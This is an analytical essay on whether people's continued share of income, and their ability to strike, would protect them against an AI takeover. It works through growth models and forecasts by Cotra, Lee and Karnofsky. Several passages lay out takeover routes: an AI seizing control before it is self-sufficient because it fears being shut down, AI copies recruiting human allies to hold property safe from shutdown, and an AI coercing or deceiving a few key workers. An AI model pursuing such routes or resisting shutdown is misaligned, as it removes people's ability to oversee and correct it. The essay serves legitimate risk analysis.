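# Whether a lasting labor share protects people against an AI takeover

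## The claim and the economics it rests on

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of resources and decisions against people's will, and people can no longer reverse it. The labor share is the fraction of total income that people receive for their work. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, which consists of produced assets such as machines, buildings, computers, robots and the AI systems that run on them. A small part goes to the owners of land and natural resources. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state, reports that the labor share in the United States has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

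Economists usually watch the labor share because they care about wages and inequality, but it may also bear on the risk of an AI takeover. An economy that pays people most of its income presumably needs them, and an AI system that needs people cannot simply push them aside. If that reasoning is sound, a forecast of the labor share is also partly a forecast of human safety. Otherwise, a high labor share could give people false reassurance about takeover.

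### A remark about strikes

*Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) contains the best-known statement of the idea. It surveys growth models and covers what AI could do to output, wages and the labor share. The paper has an October 2020 number in the working paper series of the Global Priorities Institute, a research institute at Oxford, but the text that contains the statement is dated February 3, 2023.

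Trammell and Korinek discuss catastrophic risk from AI on the last pages of their paper. They think economists had hardly touched the subject because there is "no particularly obvious mechanism" by which more automation does harm inside a standard model of production or growth. Such a model contains inputs, outputs and prices, but no superintelligent agent with goals of its own. They nevertheless see two ways economics could help. First, AI safety is a public good, so the methods economists developed for climate policy might carry over. Second, the labor share might indicate how far AI systems could get without people. To the extent that the risk comes from AIs controlling resources independently of human input, they write, models in which the labor share remains positive and significant should be reassuring. If human work remains a bottleneck, meaning the scarce input that limits output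 however much of everything else there is, then "humanity can in principle impoverish any robot overlords by going on strike". They worry more about models in which a unit of capital can grow, do research that makes capital more productive, and improve itself, all without human input.

The remark is a few sentences long and hedged. "In principle" leaves open whether anyone would strike in practice. More importantly, the opening condition limits the reassurance to AI systems that would have to manage resources without human help, and a system could also gain control with human help, by hiring people, persuading them or giving them orders. The passage is a conjecture at the end of a long survey of another subject, and Trammell and Korinek themselves call for a thorough analysis of how the economics of AI relates to AI safety, so it would be unfair to treat the passage as a worked-out position.

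The National Bureau of Economic Research version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; revised September 2025) drops the point about strikes and closes with a different comparison. It contrasts a "software-only singularity", a runaway acceleration that comes purely from automating research, with automated physical production. The particular danger of the first is that it could be fast and could fail to show up in the usual economic indicators. The second implies AI systems that can act on the material world without a human in between.

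The change is substantive, because in the same revision Trammell and Korinek expect that automating research alone would probably preserve a positive labor share. The older remark would therefore have been reassuring in one of their two dangerous cases from 2025. They give no reason for the change. It may simply reflect a shorter paper with a different readership, since they wrote the earlier version partly for technical readers from outside economics. They published the survey in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

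### Three steps from wages to safety

For the labor share to protect people against a takeover, three things have to be true:

1. AI systems, or whoever directs them, depend on human work.
2. People can withdraw that work, and would.
3. The loss would stop a takeover.

Growth economists have tools for studying dependence, and most of what follows is about it. The other two steps concern power and organization, which production models leave out by assumption.

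Humanity is not organized like a union, and a strike against an AI takeover would need people in many countries to stop work together, including people who do not believe a takeover is under way and people whom the AI systems pay well. In an economy where nothing gets made without people, a complete strike would cut off the strikers' own supplies as well as the overlords' income. People would need food within days, while a data center could stay idle for longer. The strike that would do the most damage to an AI system would therefore also be the hardest for people to keep up.

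Lost output also might not deter an AI that doesn't need income or can get it without bargaining. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of ways to handle a falling labor share, describes a scenario in which sufficiently capable AI disregards human property rights, captures all physical capital and runs the global economy without regard for what people want. People's incomes would then be whatever the AI chose, possibly zero. The survey reasonably sets this scenario aside because no tax policy would survive it, but it can't be set aside when assessing the strike argument, since an AI able to ignore property rights could presumably also ignore the right to refuse work. Lost output that takes months to have an effect would also do little to stop a seizure of control that takes a week.

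*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an AI-safety research agenda, describes a scenario in which losing economic relevance threatens human survival. Autonomous corporations outcompete and replace human institutions, and AI systems displace most people economically, leaving them no power to bid for the preservation of the species. The agenda therefore recommends coordination to keep people economically relevant. The scenario supports the worry about losing an economic role, but it does not establish that keeping one would make people safe. AI systems could depend on human labor and still control the people who provide it.

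Even so, dependence is the right place to start, because how well people organize makes no difference if AI systems do not depend on human work.

### Labor share and marginal product

A production function is a rule that gives total output, Y, for any amounts of capital, K, and labor, L. Economists usually assume that more of either input raises output, but that each added unit raises it by less than the one before. They also usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. Trammell and Korinek justify constant returns by imagining a second earth with the same labor and capital as ours, which would presumably double output.

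The marginal product of labor is the extra output from a little more labor while everything else stays the same. In a competitive market the wage settles at that level, because if a firm pays a worker less than she adds to its output, another firm can profit by offering her more. The rent on a machine likewise settles at the machine's marginal product. Under constant returns to scale, wages and rents add up to exactly the total output. The labor share is the wage times the amount of labor, divided by output.

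The whole strike argument depends on how the labor share relates to the output lost when people work less. Because the wage equals the marginal product, a 1% cut in working hours reduces output by about 0.6% when the labor share is 60%, and by about 0.05% when it is 5%. This relationship holds for any production function with competitive wages, whether or not machines can easily replace people. But it holds only for small changes, because the wage reflects what the last hour of work adds, while a general strike removes all the hours.

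Wages differ from marginal products where employers have market power, and the theory that equates the two fails altogether in research. New ideas keep raising output long after someone has paid for them, so we cannot simply assume that researchers earn what they add. Trammell and Korinek call the labor share technically undefined in models where people or machines produce the technology, though the concept remains usable for the production of ordinary goods.

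### Complements and substitutes

The economic loss from a large withdrawal of labor depends on how well capital can replace that labor. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labor and firms respond by using 2% more machines relative to labor, the elasticity is two. If firms use only 0.5% more, it is one half.

Two inputs are gross complements if their elasticity of substitution is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one. Left and right shoes are perfect complements, as are bicycle frames and wheels, because an extra unit of one is worthless without the other. If two inputs are perfect substitutes, a buyer takes whichever is cheaper.

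When one input becomes plentiful, its share of income falls if the inputs are complements and rises if they are substitutes. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the first case with food. Food and other goods substitute poorly for each other, so when food was much scarcer, its owners could charge so much that people spent a larger share of their incomes on it. That share fell as food became plentiful. Industrial and handmade goods substitute well for each other, so as factories produced more, people spent a larger share of their incomes on factory goods.

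The food example also shows that something can take up a small share of spending and still be essential, since a rich household spends only a small part of its income on food but cannot do without it.

A single equation covers all these cases. It has the name CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here A is capital-augmenting technology, which makes each unit of capital count as more units, and B is labor-augmenting technology, which does the same for workers. If B doubles, every worker counts as two, so BL is effective labor and AK is effective capital. The parameter ρ reflects how easily capital and labor substitute for each other, and equals (ε − 1)/ε, where ε is the elasticity of substitution. It is negative when they are gross complements and positive when they are gross substitutes, up to ρ = 1 for perfect substitutes, where the equation reduces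 to the sum Y = AK + BL.

When ρ = 0, the equation takes another form, Y = (AK)^a (BL)^(1−a), where a is between zero and one. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas function. Its labor share is 1 − a whatever the quantities of capital and labor.

For every other value of ρ, working out the marginal product of labor and multiplying by L/Y gives

labor share = (BL/Y)^ρ

and the capital share is (AK/Y)^ρ in the same way. If effective capital grows faster than effective labor, the ratio BL/Y falls. With ρ above zero the labor share then falls toward zero, and with ρ below zero it rises toward one. If the two grow at the same pace, the labor share stays constant at any value of ρ.

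That last case makes it hard to infer dependence from a stable labor share. Capital has long taken roughly a third of income in developed countries, and the standard explanation is that labor-augmenting technology has kept effective labor growing in step with capital. Under those conditions the share would stay constant whether labor and capital were complements or substitutes, so economists have to estimate the elasticity of substitution separately. On the evidence that Trammell and Korinek cite in their 2025 revision, labor and capital are today at least weakly gross complements, with an elasticity no greater than one.

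### What a complete strike would cost

The strike loss is the fraction of output that disappears if all human workers stop working. Its formula follows from the CES equation in a few lines.

Take ρ above zero and set labor to zero. The labor term vanishes and output falls to AK. As a fraction of what it was before, that is AK/Y. The capital share is (AK/Y)^ρ, and it is also one minus the labor share, so AK/Y equals (1 − labor share)^(1/ρ). The rest is gone:

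strike loss = 1 − (1 − labor share)^(1/ρ), for ρ above zero

When ρ is below zero, output falls to zero as labor does, because a negative power of L grows without limit as L shrinks, and the outer exponent 1/ρ, also negative, turns that large number into one near zero. Output without labor is also zero in the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies by the labor term. In both cases labor is an essential input, meaning that nothing is produced without it, and the strike loss is 100% whatever the labor share.

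| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Strike loss at a labor share of 60% | At a share of 20% | At a share of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 84% | 36% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 97% | 59% | 19% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The strike loss equals the labor share only in the top row, where substitution is perfect. In every other row the loss is larger, because the first workers add more output than the last.

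Economies with the same labor share can depend on workers to very different degrees, as the right-hand column shows. Two economies can both pay people 5% of income, yet a complete strike would stop all output in one and reduce it by a twentieth in the other. In the first, suppose that ρ is −1, effective capital is 100 and effective labor is 1,900. Output is 95, and the labor share is 95/1,900, or 5%. Workers earn little because there is so much effective labor relative to the capital available for it to work with, but nothing can be produced without them. In the second, ρ is 1, machines produce 95 units of output by themselves and people add 5.

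So the labor share measures how much output falls when labor is reduced slightly, and the strike loss measures how much it falls when all labor stops. In this equation the loss is never below the share, so a high share guarantees a high loss, but a low share doesn't determine whether the loss is high or low.

### How much leverage the loss gives

Lost output is an imperfect measure of the pressure a strike puts on the overlords, who care about their own income. Under perfect substitution, workers add BL to output and receive exactly BL in wages. If they all stop working, output falls by BL and the owners of capital still have AK, as before. At a labor share of 60%, the economy shrinks by 60% and the owners lose nothing. In general, for positive ρ, the owners lose a fraction 1 − (1 − labor share)^((1−ρ)/ρ) of their income. At a labor share of 60%, they lose 60% of it at ρ = 0.5 and about 94%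 at ρ = 0.25. If labor is essential, they lose all of it. A strike therefore reduces the overlords' income only to the extent that people and machines make each other more productive. Perfect substitutes do not, so in that case the remark about strikes fails even at today's labor share.

The figures in the table also assume that every worker stops. If a fraction r of the work continues, output falls to [(1 − labor share) + labor share × r^ρ]^(1/ρ) of its earlier level. In the economy with ρ = −1 and a labor share of 5%, a complete strike reduces output to zero, but output falls by under 5% if half the workers stop, 31% if 90% stop, and 83% if 99% stop. Under Cobb-Douglas with the same 5% share, a 99% walkout cuts output by only about 21%, and the other 79 points of the 100% loss in the table come from the last 1% of workers. Whoever runs such an economy needs the cooperation of only a small,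 well-paid group of people. At a labor share of 60%, keeping that last 1% helps much less, because a 99% walkout cuts output by about 94% under Cobb-Douglas and 98% at ρ = −1.

The best argument for the word "significant" in the original remark is that a high labor share makes a partial strike much more damaging, and people are unlikely to manage a complete one. When labor is essential, a complete strike would stop all production whatever the labor share was.

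The numbers call for some caution because economists estimate ρ from economies in which nearly everybody works, and the formula extends that estimate to an economy in which nobody does. Trammell and Korinek point out that ρ may also vary with the relative amounts of labor and capital and may change over time. The equation treats all work as the same, although a walkout by people who run power grids would do more harm than an equally large one by people who write advertisements. It also treats all output as one good. A strike that wipes out 84% of output might spare the goods an AI system cares about, such as electricity and chips, or it might hit exactly those goods.

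The formula also gives the loss only on the day of the strike, with the existing stock of capital. If the machines can build more machines, the loss shrinks afterwards. A machine economy that grows at 25% a year makes up a 60% loss in a little over four years. If the machines cannot build more, they wear out, and the loss grows with every month that people stay away.

### Four questions

What happens after the day of the strike depends on whether capital needs people to multiply and improve. In slides hosted by the Bank of England, Korinek describes the industrial age as one in which capital was reproducible and labor was the bottleneck. With advanced AI, he suggests, labor becomes reproducible too. Growth could then speed up through machines that reproduce themselves and machines that improve themselves. For the strike argument, these are two separate ways capital could stop depending on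 people, and an economy might have one without the other.

That makes four questions to put to any model of an economy with advanced AI:

1. What is the labor share? It shows what people earn and what a small stoppage costs.
2. What is the strike loss? It shows what a complete stoppage costs on the day it begins.
3. Can capital reproduce without people? If machines can mine, build, repair and power other machines, those who control them can wait out a strike.
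4. Can capital improve without people? If AI systems can do the research that makes capital more productive, an economy that needs people when a strike begins may find a way to stop needing them before it ends.

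## AI gives the instructions and people do the physical work

Trammell and Korinek illustrate the human bottleneck with an example in which AI speeds up growth only by giving instructions that people have to carry out by hand. This looks like the most favorable case for the strike argument. AI systems in such an economy can plan, manage and do research, but they can't do physical work. If people stop working, physical production stops too, except for what existing machines can make unattended, and no new machines get built. Software could still improve. The labor share is also an open question, because it depends on how people and the owners of AI divide what they produce together.

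### How much AI direction could add

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research organization Forethought, try to estimate what this arrangement could produce. They expect it to be the first phase of very fast industrial growth, before robots that build more robots, because it needs better AI but no advance in robotics. Workers would wear phones or other sensors so that AI could follow what they do and advise them in real time. AI would also redesign the processes of whole factories and coordinate large projects across many places.

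Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. A factor of about two comes from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times as much as the average worker, so someone three standard deviations above it would produce 1.6 times as much. A similar study implies 1.9 times. Another factor of about three comes from better-run organizations, since studies suggest that a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average one. They go up only two standard deviations for firms because AI could not quickly improve a firm's equipment. The last factor of two comes from people who move into manual jobs once AI does their office work. The three factors multiply to twelve, which they round to ten.

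Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note, and the figure is probably somewhat high. Good firms are productive partly because they employ good workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. And doubling the number of manual workers doubles output only if the new workers have tools and materials. On the other hand, AI direction might make people more productive than today's best workers, which Davidson and Hadshar also allow for. Even a threefold gain would be enormous by historical standards.

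Whatever its size, the gain comes only once. The number of workers and their efficiency are both limited, so Davidson and Hadshar expect further demand for physical labor to go into developing robots. Employers could have a very strong incentive to switch to them. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, and pays for itself in six weeks. This calculation leaves out electricity and repairs, and it assumes the robot can do the job. Higher pay for workers would strengthen the incentive to replace them, since the same robot would pay for itself in three weeks if they bargained their pay up to $60 an hour.

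### AI agents that hire people

A small market for AI-directed work opened in February 2026, when the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman. On this website, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) can hire people for physical jobs. The first offers included $100 for holding a sign in a crowded place and $5 for photographs of things an AI would find fascinating or confusing, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, which describes the site as probably a gimmick. Later, a Hungarian artist who wanted to test the site paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them, as Pérez Colomé (2026) reports in *Hire a human*.

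The best data come from *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), which collected the listings that public searches returned on May 31, 2026. Of 779 paid tasks, 676 had a label identifying the customer as human, 72 as an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". Physical action was required in 75% of the agent-labeled tasks and 45% of the human-labeled ones, which fits the idea that agents hire people for work the agents can't do themselves. But the agent-labeled tasks appeared under only 20 names, nobody can check the labels from public data, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as unconfirmed. More than half of the 779 tasks were marked "cancelled", and two rival sites had almost no listings.

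Liteplo himself told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. Parolari (2026) points out in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* that a person often also supplies the agent's instructions or budget, or approves the payment. So software can already find a stranger, give her a task and pay her, but hardly any AI system relies on workers hired this way.

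### What keeps AI systems running

AI systems depend far more on the people who run power plants and make hardware than on people hired through RentAHuman. An essay from the research group AI Impacts responds to a well-known scenario by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which everyone on Earth drops dead in the same second. It argues that the AI would probably stop working too. People run the power plants that supply data centers, and they make replacements for the countless parts of the grid that can break. The processors that do most AI computation last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organizations have found it hard to copy.

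A sufficiently capable AI might work out how to do all this by itself, but AI Impacts replies that it couldn't be confident of that without trying, and that people would notice the attempt. It is much easier to see whether an AI is running a chip factory than to find out whether it is deceiving people about its goals, which may be very hard. The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals and therefore needs to survive. An AI without such goals might not care whether it survived, though it would also have less reason to seize control.

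In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, used the same dependence to define a forecasting target. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if the AI systems and their physical infrastructure could keep making more copies indefinitely after every human had died. At first they might fit in more copies just by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, put up buildings and power plants, and repair all of it. AI systems that could run power plants through robots would not meet the definition if people still did the work, because the systems might fail before they could build the robots they needed.

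Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years and is more likely than not to do so within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated the question with her in Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mostly about the physical world. Lee doubts that robots will soon match human hands, or the human body's ability to keep working for decades without costly repairs. He points to a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still haven't. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart chip production. Cotra thinks the main weakness of today's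 robots is their software. She expects companies to train AI on chip workers' undocumented skills, because they badly want more chips, and expects AI to get much better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

Neither forecast comes from a model that anyone could check. Lee's examples are also about products with thin profits or heavy regulation, which are smaller problems for chip production. His point about repairs is harder to answer, because a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week of work doesn't replace anybody.

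Lee and Cotra both expect an intermediate stage much like the example from Trammell and Korinek, in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do what it tells them. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks such a society would need tens of millions of workers, because someone has to be on site when, for example, a machine jams at a mine in Chile. Cotra imagines that mostly automated production might eventually need only thousands. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes.

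That number may say more about takeover than the labor share does, since the labor share also counts work that no data center needs.

### How people and AI would divide the gain

People also depend on AI, since they lose something by doing without it. Suppose people produce 1 unit of output on their own and 3 under AI direction, and AI alone produces nothing. "AI" here can mean an AI system that acts for itself or a company that owns one.

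People and AI can't both earn what they add to output when each side bargains as a single block. If people alone produce 1 unit, AI alone produces nothing, and together they produce 3, then output falls by 3 without people and by 2 without AI. Paying both sides what they add would take 5 units, but there are only 3, so they have to bargain over the 2 units gained by working together. If they split that gain equally, people get 2 units and AI gets 1, for a labor share of two thirds. If working together raised output tenfold instead of threefold, an equal split of the gain would give people 5.5 units out of 10, or 55%.

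In the threefold case, people who refuse to work under AI direction get 1 instead of 2, and the AI gets nothing instead of 1. The strikers can still feed themselves because they keep working without the AI, so this kind of strike is much easier to sustain than the complete stoppage on which the strike-loss formula is based. But they must have access to land and machines and still know how to run farms and factories without AI instructions, which they might not after a generation of following them. If people could produce nothing on their own, an equal split would give them 1.5, and they would lose all of it by refusing.

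People do no worse by bargaining one by one than by bargaining together, as long as AI can't replace anyone who refuses to work. Suppose 100 people each produce 0.03 under AI's direction and 0.01 alone. Each person can get 0.02, because at that pay a refusal would leave both AI and the worker 0.01 worse off. But if there are more people than places, pay falls when people bargain separately. A 101st person earning 0.01 on her own would take a place for slightly more than that, so AI can use her to push everyone's pay down to about 0.01. The 100 workers then get about 1 in total and AI gets about 2, which makes the labor share about one third. If all 101 people bargained together, AI couldn't use one person to push down the others' pay.

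AI direction probably makes such competition worse. When the instructions supply the skill, one worker can replace another, and Davidson and Hadshar suggest that differences in pay might shrink as a result. They are unsure whether manual wages would rise overall, because many former office workers would be looking for the same jobs. Workers far outnumbered AI agents on RentAHuman soon after its launch, when the site claimed more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. That is about a thousand workers per agent. By October 2026, RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles. By contrast, an engineer can bargain alone over a chip factory's whole output if the factory can't run without knowledge that only she has.

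Competition can also work in people's favor. If several AI systems give equally good instructions and there aren't enough workers to go around, the AI systems' owners will bid wages up toward the full 3 units.

An AI with stocks of fuel, spare parts and money can also wait out a dispute. In the standard theory of bargaining, where the two sides take turns making offers, the side that loses less from delay gets more of the gain. If people lose twice as much from delay as AI does, they get one third of the gain of 2 and end up with 1.67. If they lose ten times as much, they get one eleventh and end up with 1.18.

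| Situation (total output 3) | People get | AI gets | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the gain | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Delay costs people twice as much | 1.67 | 1.33 | 56% |
| Equal split, but people can produce nothing alone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Delay costs people ten times as much | 1.18 | 1.82 | 39% |
| Spare workers compete for places | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| AI systems compete for scarce workers | nearly 3 | nearly 0 | nearly 100% |

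In every row, AI produces nothing without people, yet the labor share ranges from one third to almost all of output. A falling labor share in this kind of economy could therefore just mean that workers are bargaining badly, while AI needs them as much as ever. In the last row, a strike would cost the owners of AI very little income, because they earn very little to begin with.

Some stocks also last much longer than others. If a data center's processors last six years and their ages are evenly spread, a data center that can't replace them loses about a sixth of them each year. A strike by chip workers would therefore take years to do serious damage, while a strike by power plant workers would do so much sooner.

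### Taking control while people are still necessary

An AI could act against people before it is self-sufficient, as long as it has a good enough chance of becoming so before its supplies run out. Those supplies would also last longer than they do now, because the AI could use the fuel, electricity and parts that people use today. One reader of the AI Impacts essay complained that it overstates the AI's difficulties by overlooking obvious partial remedies like this. He thought the interesting question was how long an AI would need people.

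The reply that an AI would have to test its skills first is weaker when waiting is risky for the AI, since people might shut it down or build a rival with different goals. Suppose an AI estimates that it has a 30% chance of rebuilding everything without people. Acting on those odds would be a terrible gamble if it expected to be left alone, but a better bet than waiting if it thought it had an 80% chance of being shut down. Being necessary therefore protects people less when the AI sees them as a greater threat.

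Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog Cold Takes that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they all worked together to do it. In his example, the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5 or 10% of the world's roughly five billion working-age people. Those copies could earn money and use it to run more copies. People could still switch off the servers, but Karnofsky expects AI systems to find human allies who would rent or buy property for them. A fairly modest amount of property, safe from shutdown, could house a very large AI population.

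Karnofsky doesn't discuss strikes, but his argument weakens the case for relying on them. A strike reduces output, but the winner of a conflict only needs to be stronger than the other side. An AI that lost 90% of its income could still win if its opponents were weaker or had lost more. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, and only killing them would deprive the AI of their labor.

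One fair reply is that Karnofsky assumes the AI systems would coordinate with one another and leaves the reasons for later essays. Another, from a reader, is that almost everybody would lose from an AI takeover, so people would have a stronger common interest in resisting it than the parties to a civil war usually have. A third is that the protected property still needs electricity and spare parts. If these come from the ordinary economy, people can cut them off, provided they know what they are supplying.

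People doing physical work for an AI often wouldn't know that their instructions came from it. AI Impacts argues that an AI trying to enslave or persuade the workers it needs would have to win over all of them, in many countries, which is harder than winning over a small, chosen group. But the people who run power plants and chip factories already go to work because they are paid. An AI that controlled their employer wouldn't have to persuade them of anything new, while strike organizers would have to persuade them to stop working.

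Cotra accepts that AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. They might also reach self-sufficiency by manipulating or coercing some people into building what they lack. The number of people they would need is therefore crucial. Tens of millions, taken here as 50 million, is only about 1% of the world's working-age population, but still far too many to deceive or threaten one at a time. Cotra argues that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

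Some people will work without knowing what the work is for. One RentAHuman listing offered €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing gave no reason, and Pérez Colomé reports that someone did it.

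## Automation that advances forever but never finishes

Machines could also take over mental and physical work one task at a time, leaving people a shrinking share of the tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) describes an economy where this continues forever, yet people keep about two thirds of all income and nothing can be produced without them. This is the most reassuring of the standard models, provided that a real economy would stay on that path.

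### The task model

Production takes a great many tasks, and the tasks are gross complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Machines can do a fraction b of them. Only people can do the rest. Firms spread capital evenly over the first group and labor evenly over the second, so each automated task gets K/b units of capital and each human task gets L/(1 − b) units of labor. The CES equation then becomes

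Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Collecting the powers of b turns this back into the earlier equation, with A = b^((1−ρ)/ρ) and B = (1 − b)^((1−ρ)/ρ). Because ρ is negative, B rises as b rises. Automation therefore works like labor-augmenting technology, a result that surprised Aghion and colleagues. Automation also lowers A a little, because the same machines have to cover more tasks.

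When ρ = −1, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, is one half, and B is 1/(1 − b)². If machines take over half of the remaining tasks, twice as many people can work on each task that is left and half as many tasks depend on scarce labor, so effective labor quadruples. If firms automate 2% of the remaining tasks every year, effective labor grows by about 4% a year, in year 200 as well as in year 10. Output grows at the same rate as long as investment keeps up. More generally, the growth rate is the automation rate divided by 1 − ε.

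If the capital stock is worth three years of output, the capital share is b²/3 and the labor share is 1 − b²/3. A country can keep the capital stock at that level by investing 27% of output, if output grows by 4% a year and capital wears out at 5% a year. The labor share is 92% when machines do half the tasks, 73% when they do 90%, and 67% when they do 99%, which takes about 228 years. As b approaches one, the labor share tends to two thirds.

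People end up doing almost none of the tasks but earning most of the income, because everything machines do has become cheap. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which activities that are essential but hard to improve take up a growing share of spending.

A complete strike stops all output, however far automation has advanced. That includes the production of new machines, so their owners can't wait out the strike by building more. At a labor share of two thirds, a strike by half the workers cuts output by 40%, and a strike by nine tenths cuts it by 86%, even after the remaining workers move to where they are most needed.

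The labor share is less secure than the strike loss, even though automation never finishes. With these numbers, capital cannot grow faster than 22% a year, the 27% investment rate minus 5% for depreciation. If firms automated more than about 11% of the remaining tasks each year, effective labor would outgrow capital. Capital would then become the bottleneck and the labor share would fall to zero, although production would still stop without people. Aghion and colleagues mention this exception in a footnote and credit the economist Pascual Restrepo with working it out.

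The example also assumes that machines never get better at the tasks they already do. If they improve, effective capital becomes more plentiful and the labor share rises. The share then stays constant only if automation lowers it exactly as fast as better machines raise it, which Aghion and colleagues concede looks like an unlikely coincidence. They also say that economists don't know enough about what drives automation to predict which effect would be larger.

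### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure the two forces in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Charles Jones is also one of the three economists who built the 2019 model. The draft, dated March 29, 2026, covers the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail and software) from 1987 to 2017. In its model, unlike the earlier one, people and machines can improve at different rates, and firms switch a task to machines once machines are cheaper.

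Nobody records what fraction of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. They then took a simple average of the estimates. By this measure, the automated fraction in the private business sector rose from about one third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Firms therefore automated an average of 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, close to the 2% in the example above.

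Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They argue that it must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labor, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. A long strike would give firms time to automate more tasks, so it could cost them less per month than a short one.

The best evidence offered for a low elasticity of substitution is the share of income that goes to computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of income paid to owners of computing equipment fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computers substituted easily for everything else, that share should have risen.

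Total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that additional capital and labor don't explain, was 1.2% a year. Labor-augmenting technology grew by 2.3% a year, but at an elasticity of 0.3, the measured automation alone would have made it grow by 2.4%. So people barely improved at the tasks they kept, unless something else was lowering productivity. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

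Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had improved as fast as they did but firms had used them only for the tasks machines already did in 1950. At least 87% of productivity growth would not have happened, and the capital share would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%. Nearly all income would have gone to workers, so a labor share of around 60% depends on automation continuing.

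These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate was half the measured one, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic and warn that the numbers may change. Some already have. In an earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's February blog post *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), machines outpaced people by at least 5 points a year. In the March abstract, the figure is at least 3. The direction of the two forces seems more reliable than their size.

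Jones and Tonetti project future growth by assuming that automation speeds up research as well as production. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in the private business sector, economic growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth nears 10% a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people keep doing some essential tasks.

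Even perfect automation of part of the economy raises total output by only a limited amount while the rest still needs people. Software is about 2% of output, and doing all of it infinitely well would raise total output by about 1%. Doing half of all human work infinitely well, roughly the cognitive half, would raise total output by less than a fifth.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, argues that AI has broken the historical pattern because earlier machines each did one kind of job, while current AI systems apply what they learn on one task to others. It adds that the data mostly end too early to reflect this change. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical human workers around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The point about the data is fair, but the date for robots rests mainly on extending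 progress at cognitive tasks to physical ones, a step Lee and Cotra disagree about.

The post's second point is more damaging to the strike argument. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include caring for a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten, rewiring an old building and playing professional sports. Bayesian Investor replies that the work people still do after 2030 mostly won't be needed for economic expansion. A strike could then reduce output, as the equation measures it, to zero without cutting off what an AI system needs.

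Weak links also give leverage to anyone who can break one. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that someone could use a powerful AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab, doing great harm by damaging a single link. Workers exploit the same weakness when they stop doing an essential task. But an AI that can attack software might break a link faster than people can organize a strike.

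### When the tasks run out

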